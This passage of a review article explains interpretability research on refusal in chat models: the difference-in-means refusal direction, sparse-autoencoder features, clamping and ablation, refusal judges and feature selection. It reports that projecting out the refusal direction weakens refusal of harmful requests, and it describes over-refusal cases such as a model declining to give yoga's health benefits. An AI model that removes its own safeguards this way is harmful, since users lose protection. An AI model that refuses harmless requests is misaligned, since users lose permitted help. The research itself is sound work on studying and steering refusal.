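# Sparse-autoencoder feature analyses of refusal in language models

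## Refusal, the refusal direction and sparse autoencoders

A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training also teaches the model to decline some requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the user's request, often with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Most research concerns refusals of harmful requests, but models decline for other reasons too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also study requests that leave out necessary information, ask for things the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person with a body.

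A model can fail at refusal in two ways. In a missed refusal, it helps with something it should have declined, and the potential harm grows with the model's abilities. In an over-refusal, it declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Developers have to limit both errors, because a model that declined everything would never miss a refusal but would be useless. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both errors in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and which error was more frequent depended on the test set. On WildGuard, which includes prompts that disguise their purpose, the model refused only 58.33% of the unsafe prompts and 6.03% of the safe ones. On XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are blunt and whose safe prompts contain alarming words, it refused 90.50% of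 the unsafe prompts and 21.60% of the safe ones.

To find out what produces the replies those figures describe, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, then change that activity to see whether the reply changes.

### The residual stream and the difference-in-means direction

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also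 add a vector to the residual stream partway through, and later layers then receive the sum. Below, h stands for the residual stream at one position and one layer.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this vector. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded h at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the reply begins. They averaged each group and subtracted:

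difference = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

The result is the difference-in-means direction. Each combination of layer and formatting token gives one candidate, so the team tested the candidates on separate prompts. They kept a vector that produced refusals when added and, when removed, weakened refusal with little effect on responses to harmless prompts.

With r as the chosen vector scaled to length one, the two operations are:

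- adding the direction: h′ = h + αr
- projecting it out: h′ = h − (h·r)r

The number α sets the strength of the push. The dot product h·r is the amount of h that lies along r, so the second formula removes only that part of h. Arditi and colleagues add the raw difference between the two means, which is the same as setting α to the distance between them, while Joad and colleagues scale r to length one and choose α separately.

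In a toy example with three-number activations, the harmful mean is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation h = (3, 1, 2) has a component along r of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding r to h with α = 5 gives (6, 5, 2), which raises that component to 7.6. Projecting r out of h subtracts 2.6r, or (1.56, 2.08, 0), and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose component along r is 0. The third number stays at 2 in both cases because the third entry of r is 0.

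Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found large effects. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests, which suggests that it is enough to cause refusal. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Projecting the direction out lowered refusal on 100 harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal depends on it.

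*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) has a useful control for the possibility that any sufficiently large disturbance might change refusal. Its direction comes from a different contrast, the mean shift in activation between a text and an altered version of it. In eight models, refusal rose and fell with the dose along the model's own direction. At the larger dose, adding the direction to unaltered text raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions of the same length, at right angles to the model's own, moved refusal by at most 0.02.

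The direction's effect is much clearer than its meaning. The prompts in the harmful group have harmful content, and the model is also about to decline them, so subtracting the means captures both differences. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorts the prompts by outcome, subtracting the mean for prompts that the model answered from the mean for prompts that it refused. This ties the vector more closely to refusal, but it probably does not separate refusal from harmfulness, since the prompts that a model refuses tend to be the harmful ones.

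### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + error

Each dictionary entry i is a feature with a decoder direction dᵢ, which is fixed after training, and an activation value zᵢ, which the SAE computes from each h. The vector b is a constant, and the error is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training reduces the error while keeping all but a few of the zᵢ at zero.

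"Sparse" refers to this restriction, and the method depends on it. A dictionary usually has many more entries than h has numbers, so the same h can be written as a sum in many ways. An SAE that could use every entry at once would reproduce h very well with features that correspond to nothing recognisable. When only a few entries are available at a time, training tends to produce directions that recur in the data as units. The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained for Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 features, eight times the length of h, and uses 32 of them at each token.

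SAEs in this work commonly use one of two rules to decide which feature values to keep. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the encoder (the half of the SAE that takes h as input) computes 2.1, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 for four features. Top-k with k = 2 keeps 2.1 and 0.9. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps only 2.1. Top-k therefore fixes the number of active features in advance, while JumpReLU lets it vary from token to token.

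Training yields numbers and directions without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it reaches its highest values and have a language model summarise what they have in common. The resulting label is only a guess about the feature's inputs, based on the strongest examples and leaving out the many weaker ones. It does not describe what the model does when someone turns the feature up. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier work in which labels described a feature's contexts well but failed to predict the effect of steering with it.

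Feature labels can be misleading in refusal research. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a set of features that affect refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of which has the automatic label "references to advertising and promotional content". For this reason, they warn against picking features by label and test the causal effect first. Joad and colleagues found that the labels of several features changed with the example prompts. The same features received labels about harm when the prompts came from SorryBench, a collection of unsafe requests, and labels about the model's limited abilities when the prompts came from CoCoNot, a collection that covers other grounds for declining.

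### Changing one feature at a time

Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c during generation. In the version that O'Brien and colleagues use, the SAE encodes h, the researcher replaces zᵢ with c, the SAE decodes the edited values, and the researcher adds the original error back. Every term except the edited one cancels out:

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping thus adds a multiple of one decoder direction, and the multiple depends on how active the feature already was. Ablating the feature is the case c = 0, which gives h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ. Scaling multiplies the activation by a factor k, which gives h′ = h + (k − 1)zᵢdᵢ.

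The literature does not consistently distinguish clamping (setting an activation directly) from scaling (multiplying it). Yeo and colleagues often write "clamping" where they multiply. Their refusal features were close to zero on harmless prompts, so scaling did very little there, and the team had to set the activations directly to induce refusals.

Keeping the error term matters as well. Without it, the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so the model loses whatever the SAE missed, even if nobody edits a feature. O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect by swapping in the reconstruction with no steering. Phi-3 Mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.80% to 66.46%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 82.50% to 85.67%. These changes are modest, but they are unrelated to refusal. In their ablation tests, Joad and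 colleagues replaced the original activation with the decoded one, so their results combine the effect of removing the chosen features with the effect of losing the error term.

The toy activation h = (3, 1, 2) can serve again. Suppose that b is zero and an SAE splits h as follows:

- feature A, with activation 2 and direction (1, 0, 0), contributes (2, 0, 0)
- feature B, with activation 1 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), contributes (0.6, 0.8, 0)
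- feature C, with activation 1.9 and direction (0, 0, 1), contributes (0, 0, 1.9)
- the error is (0.4, 0.2, 0.1)

The four parts add up to (3, 1, 2). Feature B has exactly the direction r from the earlier example. No feature in a real dictionary would match r exactly, but the match here makes the operations easy to compare.

| Edit | Calculation | Result h′ | Amount along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
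| Add r with α = 5 | h + 5r | (6, 5, 2) | 7.6 |
| Project out r | h − 2.6r | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| Clamp B at 4 | h + (4 − 1)d | (4.8, 3.4, 2) | 5.6 |
| Ablate B | h + (0 − 1)d | (2.4, 0.2, 2) | 1.6 |
| Scale B by 3 | h + (3 − 1) × 1 × d | (4.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.6 |

Ablating feature B leaves a component of 1.6 along r, even though B points exactly along r. Of this, 1.2 comes from feature A, which points partly along r, and 0.4 comes from the reconstruction error. Projecting out r removes the whole component regardless of its source, while ablating a feature removes only that feature's contribution. A weak result from ablating a single feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature is unrelated to refusal.

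### Measuring refusal

All of these experiments need a way to decide whether a reply is a refusal, and no available method is fully reliable.

Phrase matching is the simplest way to detect refusals. Arditi and colleagues compiled twelve phrases, including "I apologize" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. This method errs in both directions. One reply in their paper first declines, then outlines what the user wanted, but still counts as a refusal. In another example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B replies that no such proof exists. That reply contains none of the phrases, so it counts as compliance, although nothing in it is harmful.

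A quicker variant skips generating the reply and uses only the model's probabilities for the first token. It estimates the probability of refusal, P, by summing the probabilities of the tokens in R, the set of tokens that usually begin a refusal. Arditi and colleagues convert P to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The method is fast enough to screen hundreds of candidate vectors, but it is crude. For Gemma and Llama-3, R holds only the token "I", which also begins the flat-Earth reply ("I'm happy to help!"). The method therefore works only if a model's helpful replies seldom start that way. The tokens also depend on the language, so *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) had to pick a separate set for each language from the typical openings of replies to harmful prompts.

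Many studies now use a second language model as a judge. These judges assess different things, which is easy to overlook when comparing results. Llama Guard classifies a reply as safe or unsafe. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, checks whether the reply carries out the request. WildGuard's classifier is the only one of the three that measures refusal itself. It separately assesses whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

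A study that counts every "safe" reply as a refusal will misclassify incoherent text. Strong edits to activations can make a model repeat one word or wander off the subject, and such a reply is harmless without being a refusal. Yeo and colleagues found Llama Guard unreliable on such text, although their account is inconsistent. They report in the main text that it gives incoherent replies low risk scores, but in the appendix that it flags nonsense as unsafe. They switched to the HarmBench classifier, which does not count irrelevant or nonsensical replies as harmful compliance. That is the right choice for counting harmful replies, but it does not help with counting refusals, because the classifier labels both garbled replies and polite refusals as harmless.

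Dedicated refusal judges may have a similar weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified one feature very strongly in Llama 3.1 8B, the WildGuard judge still classified 91.38% of replies to unsafe prompts as refusals. At that strength, the model's GSM8K score fell from 78.85% to 0.91% and its MMLU score fell from 67.95% to 3.69%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model may have collapsed into constant refusal, or the judge may have been counting damaged text as refusals. Because the refusal rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, it deserves little trust when reported without an accuracy score.

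Judges also have to classify replies that partly comply and partly refuse. The standard XSTest instructions sort replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as a warning followed by an answer. O'Brien and colleagues count partial refusals as full ones. Under that rule, a model that adds warnings more often but still answers will show a higher refusal rate on unsafe prompts and a higher over-refusal rate on safe ones.

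The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of judge. A useful test set includes both prompts the model should decline and prompts it should answer, so that a general rise in refusals counts against the model. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and the safe ones deliberately use words associated with danger. The non-adversarial part of WildGuard's test set that Joad and colleagues use has 485 prompts to decline and 430 to answer. Phi-3 Mini already refuses about nine in ten unsafe XSTest prompts, which leaves little room to show an improvement. The labels in both sets also reflect someone's judgment about which prompts a model should refuse.

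Researchers sometimes rebalance these sets, which changes what the percentages mean. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 prompts, with 50 from each of four groups: harmful prompts that the unedited model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. The unedited model therefore scores 50% on refusal, over-refusal and overall accuracy. If steering makes the model refuse everything, refusal and over-refusal both rise to 100%, while accuracy stays at 50%. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would think the steering had completely succeeded. Readers also can't directly compare these rates with rates on a set that wasn't selected this way.

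### From one direction to a list of features

The difference-in-means direction gives a single number for each activation, its component along r. In the toy example that number was 2.6, which the SAE broke down into 1.2 from feature A, 1.0 from feature B and 0.4 that the dictionary did not explain. Two prompts could have the same total for different reasons, one because it asks for a weapon and the other because it contains the word "kill", and the total alone would not distinguish them.

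Researchers hope that SAE features match real parts of the process by which a model refuses. Whether features also steer a model better than r does is a separate, more practical question. Yeo and colleagues argue that a model represents harm and refusal with separate sets of features, and Joad and colleagues argue that different kinds of refusal share a core of common features. If claims like these hold up, researchers could use a list of features to find where a mistaken refusal begins, which they cannot do with an average over a few hundred prompts. But any vector can be split into parts, so getting a list of features from an SAE does not show that they match real parts of the process. The dictionary may also lack the feature that matters, part of the refusal may be in the SAE's reconstruction error, and the feature labels may be misleading. It therefore remains open what researchers can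 learn from a list of features about why a model refuses that they could not learn from one direction.

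## Choosing a dictionary that can represent refusal

An SAE can reveal a refusal feature only if it learned one in training. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the text and the model that supply the training activations, the layer, the number of features (the width), how many of them may be active at once (the sparsity), and which token positions to include. Researchers who download an already trained SAE inherit most of these choices.

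### Training text

The best evidence on training text comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The team wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat formatting so that only the content differed. They then trained two more SAEs in the same way on the base model (the model before chat training).

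The usual quality measures show a moderate difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, and the last column shows how much the loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Model | Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
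|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| Chat | Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
| Chat | LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |
| Chat | Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |
| Base | LMSYS | LMSYS | 54 | 80.07% | 0.159 |
| Base | Pile | Pile | 56 | 79.33% | 0.274 |

On conversations, the Pile SAE explains about six points less variance than the LMSYS SAE. To see what this meant for refusal, the team passed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE and took the difference in means of the reconstructions. The constant b cancels out, which leaves a weighted sum of decoder directions:

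rebuilt difference = Σ (mean zᵢ on harmful prompts − mean zᵢ on harmless prompts) dᵢ

In the earlier toy example, the true difference was (3, 4, 0). A dictionary with a feature along (0.6, 0.8, 0) can reconstruct it with that feature alone, if the feature's mean activation is 5 higher on harmful prompts. A dictionary with features along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) needs both. With only the first, the closest possible reconstruction is (3, 0, 0). Its cosine similarity to the true difference is 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and the squared error is 16/25, or 64%, of the difference's squared length.

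The LMSYS SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the Pile SAE by both measures, and with far fewer features. The team ranked each SAE's features by the size of their weights in the sum, kept the top k, and refitted the weights to the true direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the direction better than a single LMSYS SAE feature did.

The LMSYS SAE's features were also easier to interpret than the Pile SAE's. Two of its top three respond to the formatting tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal, and the third responds to the same tokens after a harmless request. The Pile SAE also has a top feature for the end of harmless instructions, but its other two often respond to the end of the assistant's reply and to line breaks in text about chemistry.

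To test causation, Kissane and colleagues took the feature closest to the refusal direction in each SAE and projected its decoder direction out of the chat model's activations. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the LMSYS feature's direction lowered refusal more than removing the Pile feature's, and slightly more than removing the difference-in-means direction itself. They read some of the replies to check that the model still wrote sensibly, but did not measure accuracy or how harmful the replies were.

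The Pile SAE's closest feature often responds to words such as "bomb" wherever they occur, so it looks more like a harm feature. The team thinks this is because web text often mentions harm but rarely contains a harmful instruction, so a feature for such instructions would be of little use in an SAE with a limited number of features. They did not test whether a wider Pile SAE would solve the problem.

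The study covers one small model, one type of SAE and one training run per dataset. The single run matters because the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when their starting weights differed. Chance seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as one feature versus 32, but repeated runs would show whether it does.

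Training text can probably be too narrow as well. Someone replying in the post's comments guesses that an SAE trained only on refusals would use its spare features for niche combinations of concepts, a problem known as feature splitting.

### Base model or chat model

Refusal is largely a product of chat training, so a chat model's own activations seem the natural choice for training an SAE to study it. But training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and one base-model SAE could serve every chat model built on the same base. The same group had tested this a few months earlier in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained SAEs on the Pile for the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and ran both on the chat model. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat SAE by 0.08. The gap in explained variance was larger, with 60.9% for the base SAE and 69.2% for the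 chat SAE.

Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different, and for a small group of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The team left these tokens out of the figures above. They make up less than 1% of tokens, but including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model to 32.2%. Fine-tuning that SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

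The two studies are compatible because the transfer study changes the model and keeps the text fixed, while the refusal study mainly changes the text. The Mistral results suggest that the text matters more. On replies that the chat model had written to about 50 instructions, the chat SAE explained 54.4% of the variance, about 15 points less than on the Pile. With the base SAE, the figure fell by a further 5 points. Among the four Qwen dictionaries, the base-model SAE trained on LMSYS rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its closest single feature was also closer to that direction. Chat text therefore seems to matter more than chat-model activations for representing refusal, although this rests on one small model.

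Yeo and colleagues found a similar benefit in Gemma 2 2B. They trained base-model SAEs for five middle layers further on LMSYS conversations, which raised the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true refusal directions from 0.86 to 0.98. Even with the best scaling, 26% of the true direction's squared length is unexplained at 0.86, compared with 4% at 0.98. When they inserted the SAEs while the model processed its own replies, the original SAEs raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.18, depending on the layer, and the retrained ones raised it by 0.02 to 0.04. Yeo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant because they select features from the prompt. It would matter more in an experiment that replaces activations throughout a reply.

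### Layer, width, sparsity and token position

Researchers often choose a layer where the difference-in-means direction already changes refusal. Kissane and colleagues did this, as did He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. He, Wang and colleagues searched only the first 80% of layers, because a direction near the end may only suppress the words of a refusal. A single layer is enough for steering, but tracing how harmful content leads to refusal requires dictionaries at several depths.

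Reconstruction quality also varies with depth. He and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and gradually better after that. SAEs on attention outputs generally preserved it less well than those on the residual stream.

A wider dictionary can represent rarer concepts, and harmful requests are rare in web text. But it may also split one useful feature into several narrow ones, or let a specific feature take over some of the cases that a broader feature should cover. He and colleagues suggest these two effects explain why, for attention outputs, they found 65,000 features less stable than 16,000 at the same sparsity. Allowing more active features makes the explanation of each activation longer. In their tests, raising the target from 80 to 160 active features hardly changed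 explained variance but generally preserved the model's predictions better.

Refusal features tend to activate most strongly on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. When Yeo and colleagues left those tokens out, the features' activations dropped sharply in both models they studied. A dictionary trained on plain text without chat formatting was never trained on activations at these positions. The start-of-text marker is usually worth excluding, since its activations are abnormally large and it comes before any of the user's words.

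### Public dictionaries

Most researchers can't afford to train an SAE for every layer, so what they can study depends on which collections are public. The table draws mainly on a comparison by He and colleagues, whose own collection is in the last row.

| Collection | Models | Version | Training text | Features per SAE | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Base | Proprietary | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
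| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Not specified | Proprietary | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | SlimPajama | 32,000 or 128,000 | Top-k |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Base | Proprietary | 32,000 to 80,000 | Top-k |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Chat | FineWeb-Edu | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |

The comparison is not exhaustive. Kissane and colleagues, for example, mention Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million features. The "Base" entries for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope describe the SAEs that Yeo and colleagues used.

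Qwen3-Instruct SAE trains its dictionaries on the chat model but uses text from educational web pages, a pairing that did poorly in the Qwen1.5 comparison. Its quality scores come from held-out pages of the same kind, so they are weak evidence of quality on conversations. The dictionaries did contain a feature that raised refusal in the 1.7B and 4B models, so training on web text can still produce a usable feature. For the 8B model, the collection covers only the first nine layers. The team had not yet released the weights when the paper appeared.

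### Crosscoders

A separate SAE for each model makes it hard to see what chat training changed, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has one activation value, computed from the two models' activations together, and two decoder directions:

h(base) = Σ zᵢdᵢ(base) + b(base) + error(base)

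h(chat) = Σ zᵢdᵢ(chat) + b(chat) + error(chat)

Researchers call a feature chat-only if its base direction has almost no length, so that it contributes only to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this label is often wrong. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web and chat text. The original training method penalises the length of decoder directions, which can shrink a useful base direction to zero. It can also assign one shared concept to different features in the two models. This method produced 3,176 chat-only features, of which 2,132 were also substantially present in the base model. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of text, produced 134 chat-only features, of which only one was mislabelled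 in this way.

Several of the 134 concern refusal, each with a different trigger. One responds strongly to a question about building a bomb and not at all to a remark about disliking French people, while another does the reverse. A third responds to sensitive content in general, and a fourth becomes active after the model has refused. Minder and colleagues tested the first two by adding their directions while the chat model read a question about making cheese. The bomb-related feature led the model to say that it couldn't give instructions, citing complexity and safety, and the other led it to object to harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

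These results suggest that chat training gives a model several routes to refusal, but they do not show that it creates the features from nothing, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that becomes active in new situations. The Qwen comparison gives some reason to suspect that the concepts are old, since a base-model SAE already had a feature close to the chat model's refusal direction.

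Crosscoders also miss part of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap in next-token predictions near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies, where the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. The higher early figure is encouraging for studying refusal, which usually shows in the first few words.

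Later work applies crosscoders to other pairs of models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning and reports a "safety persona" feature associated with words such as "cannot" and with ethical language. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, using equal parts web text and conversations.

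### Signs of an unsuitable dictionary

The first check is reconstruction error on the tokens where refusal develops, which are the formatting tokens after harmful requests and the opening words of refusals. An average over ordinary text can hide high error on these tokens. Kissane and colleagues' two chat-model SAEs differed by only six points of explained variance on conversations, yet one needed dozens of features to match a single feature from the other.

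A second check is to insert the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term or any edit, and count refusals again. If refusals change, the dictionary has lost something that refusal depends on. The rise in loss on the prompt is a poor substitute for this check. On harmful prompts, all five base-model SAEs that Yeo and colleagues tested in Gemma gave a lower loss than the untouched model, though they are very unlikely to have improved it. Chat training does not teach a model to predict the user's words, so the loss on replies is more informative.

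The third check is to rebuild the refusal direction from k features and see how quickly the error falls as k grows. Krzyzanowski's early observation that the direction was spread over many features of a Gemma Scope SAE led to the Qwen study. Needing a handful of features is fine, since the difference in means probably mixes harm with refusal and a good dictionary might separate them. Needing hundreds suggests that the dictionary lacks the relevant concepts or has split them into fragments. A low error at very large k doesn't show that the dictionary is good, because once the number of linearly independent decoder directions equals the dimension of h, they can rebuild any direction.

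## Finding candidate refusal features

A dictionary that represents refusal well still contains tens of thousands of features, and probably only a few of them matter for refusal. The direct way to check a feature is to change it and read the model's replies. Testing all 24,576 features of the Phi-3 Mini SAE on 250 prompts would require about six million replies. Researchers therefore pick candidates with a score or filter that takes little compute, and test only those.

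A feature can become a candidate because it responds to a topic such as explosives, to harmful requests in general, or to the wording of refusals, such as apologies. Most selection methods mix at least two of these.

### Features active in one refusal

The simplest method finds candidates with a single prompt. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and listed every feature that was active on at least two tokens of the refusal. This left fewer than 100 features. They then amplified each candidate on 250 random WildGuard prompts to see which ones made the model refuse more often. This took at most 25,000 replies per clamp value.

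The method needs no labelled prompts or comparison set, but it does not rank the features it finds. A refusal is an ordinary English sentence about a particular subject, so features for negation, the first person or incendiary weapons can all appear among the candidates. The paper shows a sample of the features active in this refusal, and only five of them changed refusal when amplified.

The search can also miss relevant features because it covers only the reply. The refusal features that Yeo et al. studied peak on the formatting tokens before the reply, and a feature that is active there but not in the reply would never become a candidate. The search would also miss a feature specific to another kind of refusal, such as declining to give medical advice. He et al. use a similar filter that requires at least five active tokens, and they test every feature that passes.

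### Comparing activations on two sets of prompts

With two sets of prompts, researchers can rank every feature by its activation difference:

Δᵢ = mean zᵢ on harmful prompts − mean zᵢ on harmless prompts

The features this score finds depend on which token positions it uses. In their Qwen study, Kissane and colleagues used the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. Yeo and colleagues took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, then averaged over prompts. They had first tried averaging over the tokens in each prompt, but the resulting features had much less effect on refusal. However, the maximum can come from a single token, so a feature that responds only to the word "bomb" can score highly. This may partly explain why the method often selected irrelevant features in their comparison.

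Some versions keep only positive differences. *ContrastiveSteer*, the selection method in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), sets negative differences to zero and divides the rest by the largest, so scores run from 0 to 1. It finds topic features by comparing text on a target topic with general text. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, so comparing them with the same score will find topic features too, unless the harmless prompts cover the same subjects.

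A baseline can differ from the method it is attributed to. *REINS* (2026) attributes one baseline to O'Brien and colleagues and describes it as ranking features by the difference between harmful and harmless activations, but the original method does not compare the two.

Joad and colleagues ignore the size of the activation and count how often each feature is active at all:

firing-rate differenceᵢ = share of refused harmful prompts with zᵢ > 0 − share of answered harmless prompts with zᵢ > 0

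They leave out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They measure feature activity only at the token just before the reply, which they treat as the point where the response is already determined. For each kind of refusal, they keep the ten features with the highest positive scores. In a validation sweep from 1 to 15 features, smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones added noise.

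Correlation is a third option. CorrSteer, another baseline in *REINS*, selects features whose activations correlate with successful behaviour, which here means refusing a harmful request. If each prompt has a label of 1 for "refused" and 0 for "answered", the correlation is closely related to the activation difference:

correlationᵢ = (mean zᵢ on refused prompts − mean zᵢ on answered prompts) × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of zᵢ

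Here p is the share of refused prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation favours consistent features over merely large ones. Three invented features show how much the scores can differ. The example uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one.

| Feature | Value on harmful prompts | Value on harmless prompts | Activation difference | Firing-rate difference | Correlation |
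|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but strong | 20 on one prompt in five, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Steady | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always on | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The activation difference ranks the rare feature above the steady one, although the rare feature doesn't fire on 80% of harmful prompts and could be specific to a single topic. The firing-rate difference ranks the steady feature first but scores the always-on feature zero, even though it is ten times as active on harmful prompts. Correlation identifies both the steady and always-on features, but it requires enough refused and answered prompts to compare. According to *REINS*, CorrSteer depends on refusals that occur naturally in the calibration data.

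In a small prompt set, a feature's firing rate can differ between prompt types by chance. Some of the prompt sets that Joad and colleagues use may have as few as 32 prompts of each type. At that size, a feature that is active on half of all prompts regardless of type would typically show a firing-rate difference of about 0.125. In a large dictionary, some unrelated features will show considerably larger differences, so it is worth recomputing the scores on fresh prompts.

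### How activation differences add up to the refusal direction

The difference-in-means direction and the list of activation differences describe the same contrast. The rebuilt difference in the Qwen study was the sum Σ Δᵢdᵢ, which leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Averaging h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + error over each set of prompts and subtracting the two averages cancels b but keeps the errors:

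difference = Σ Δᵢdᵢ + (mean error on harmful prompts − mean error on harmless prompts)

The left side is the refusal direction r before scaling to length one. The equation holds exactly for any SAE because the error term contains whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It requires plain averages over the same prompts at the same layer and token position, so it fails if Δᵢ is computed from each feature's maximum over the prompt.

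The identity suggests judging a feature's part in r by either its weight Δᵢ or the cosine similarity between its decoder direction dᵢ and r. These measures can disagree because decoder directions overlap.

Suppose there are two features and no error. Feature 1 has direction d₁ = (1, 0) and an activation difference of 3. Feature 2 has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation difference of 1. Then:

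difference = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

The length of this vector is √(3.6² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.69. Its cosine similarity is 3.6 / 3.69 ≈ 0.98 with d₁ and (3.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) / 3.69 = 2.8 / 3.69 ≈ 0.76 with d₂. Feature 2 has a third of feature 1's weight but more than three quarters of its cosine similarity. Feature 2 contributes only 1 of the 2.8 in the second calculation, and feature 1 contributes the other 1.8 because d₁ points partly along d₂.

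A feature that is never active can also score well. A third feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activation difference of zero contributes nothing to the sum, but its cosine similarity to the sum is 0.91, higher than feature 2's. Conversely, a feature that is more active on harmful prompts can have a negative cosine similarity. If d₂ were (−0.6, 0.8), the sum would be (2.4, 0.8), and feature 2's cosine similarity would be −0.32.

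Multiplying the two measures avoids both problems:

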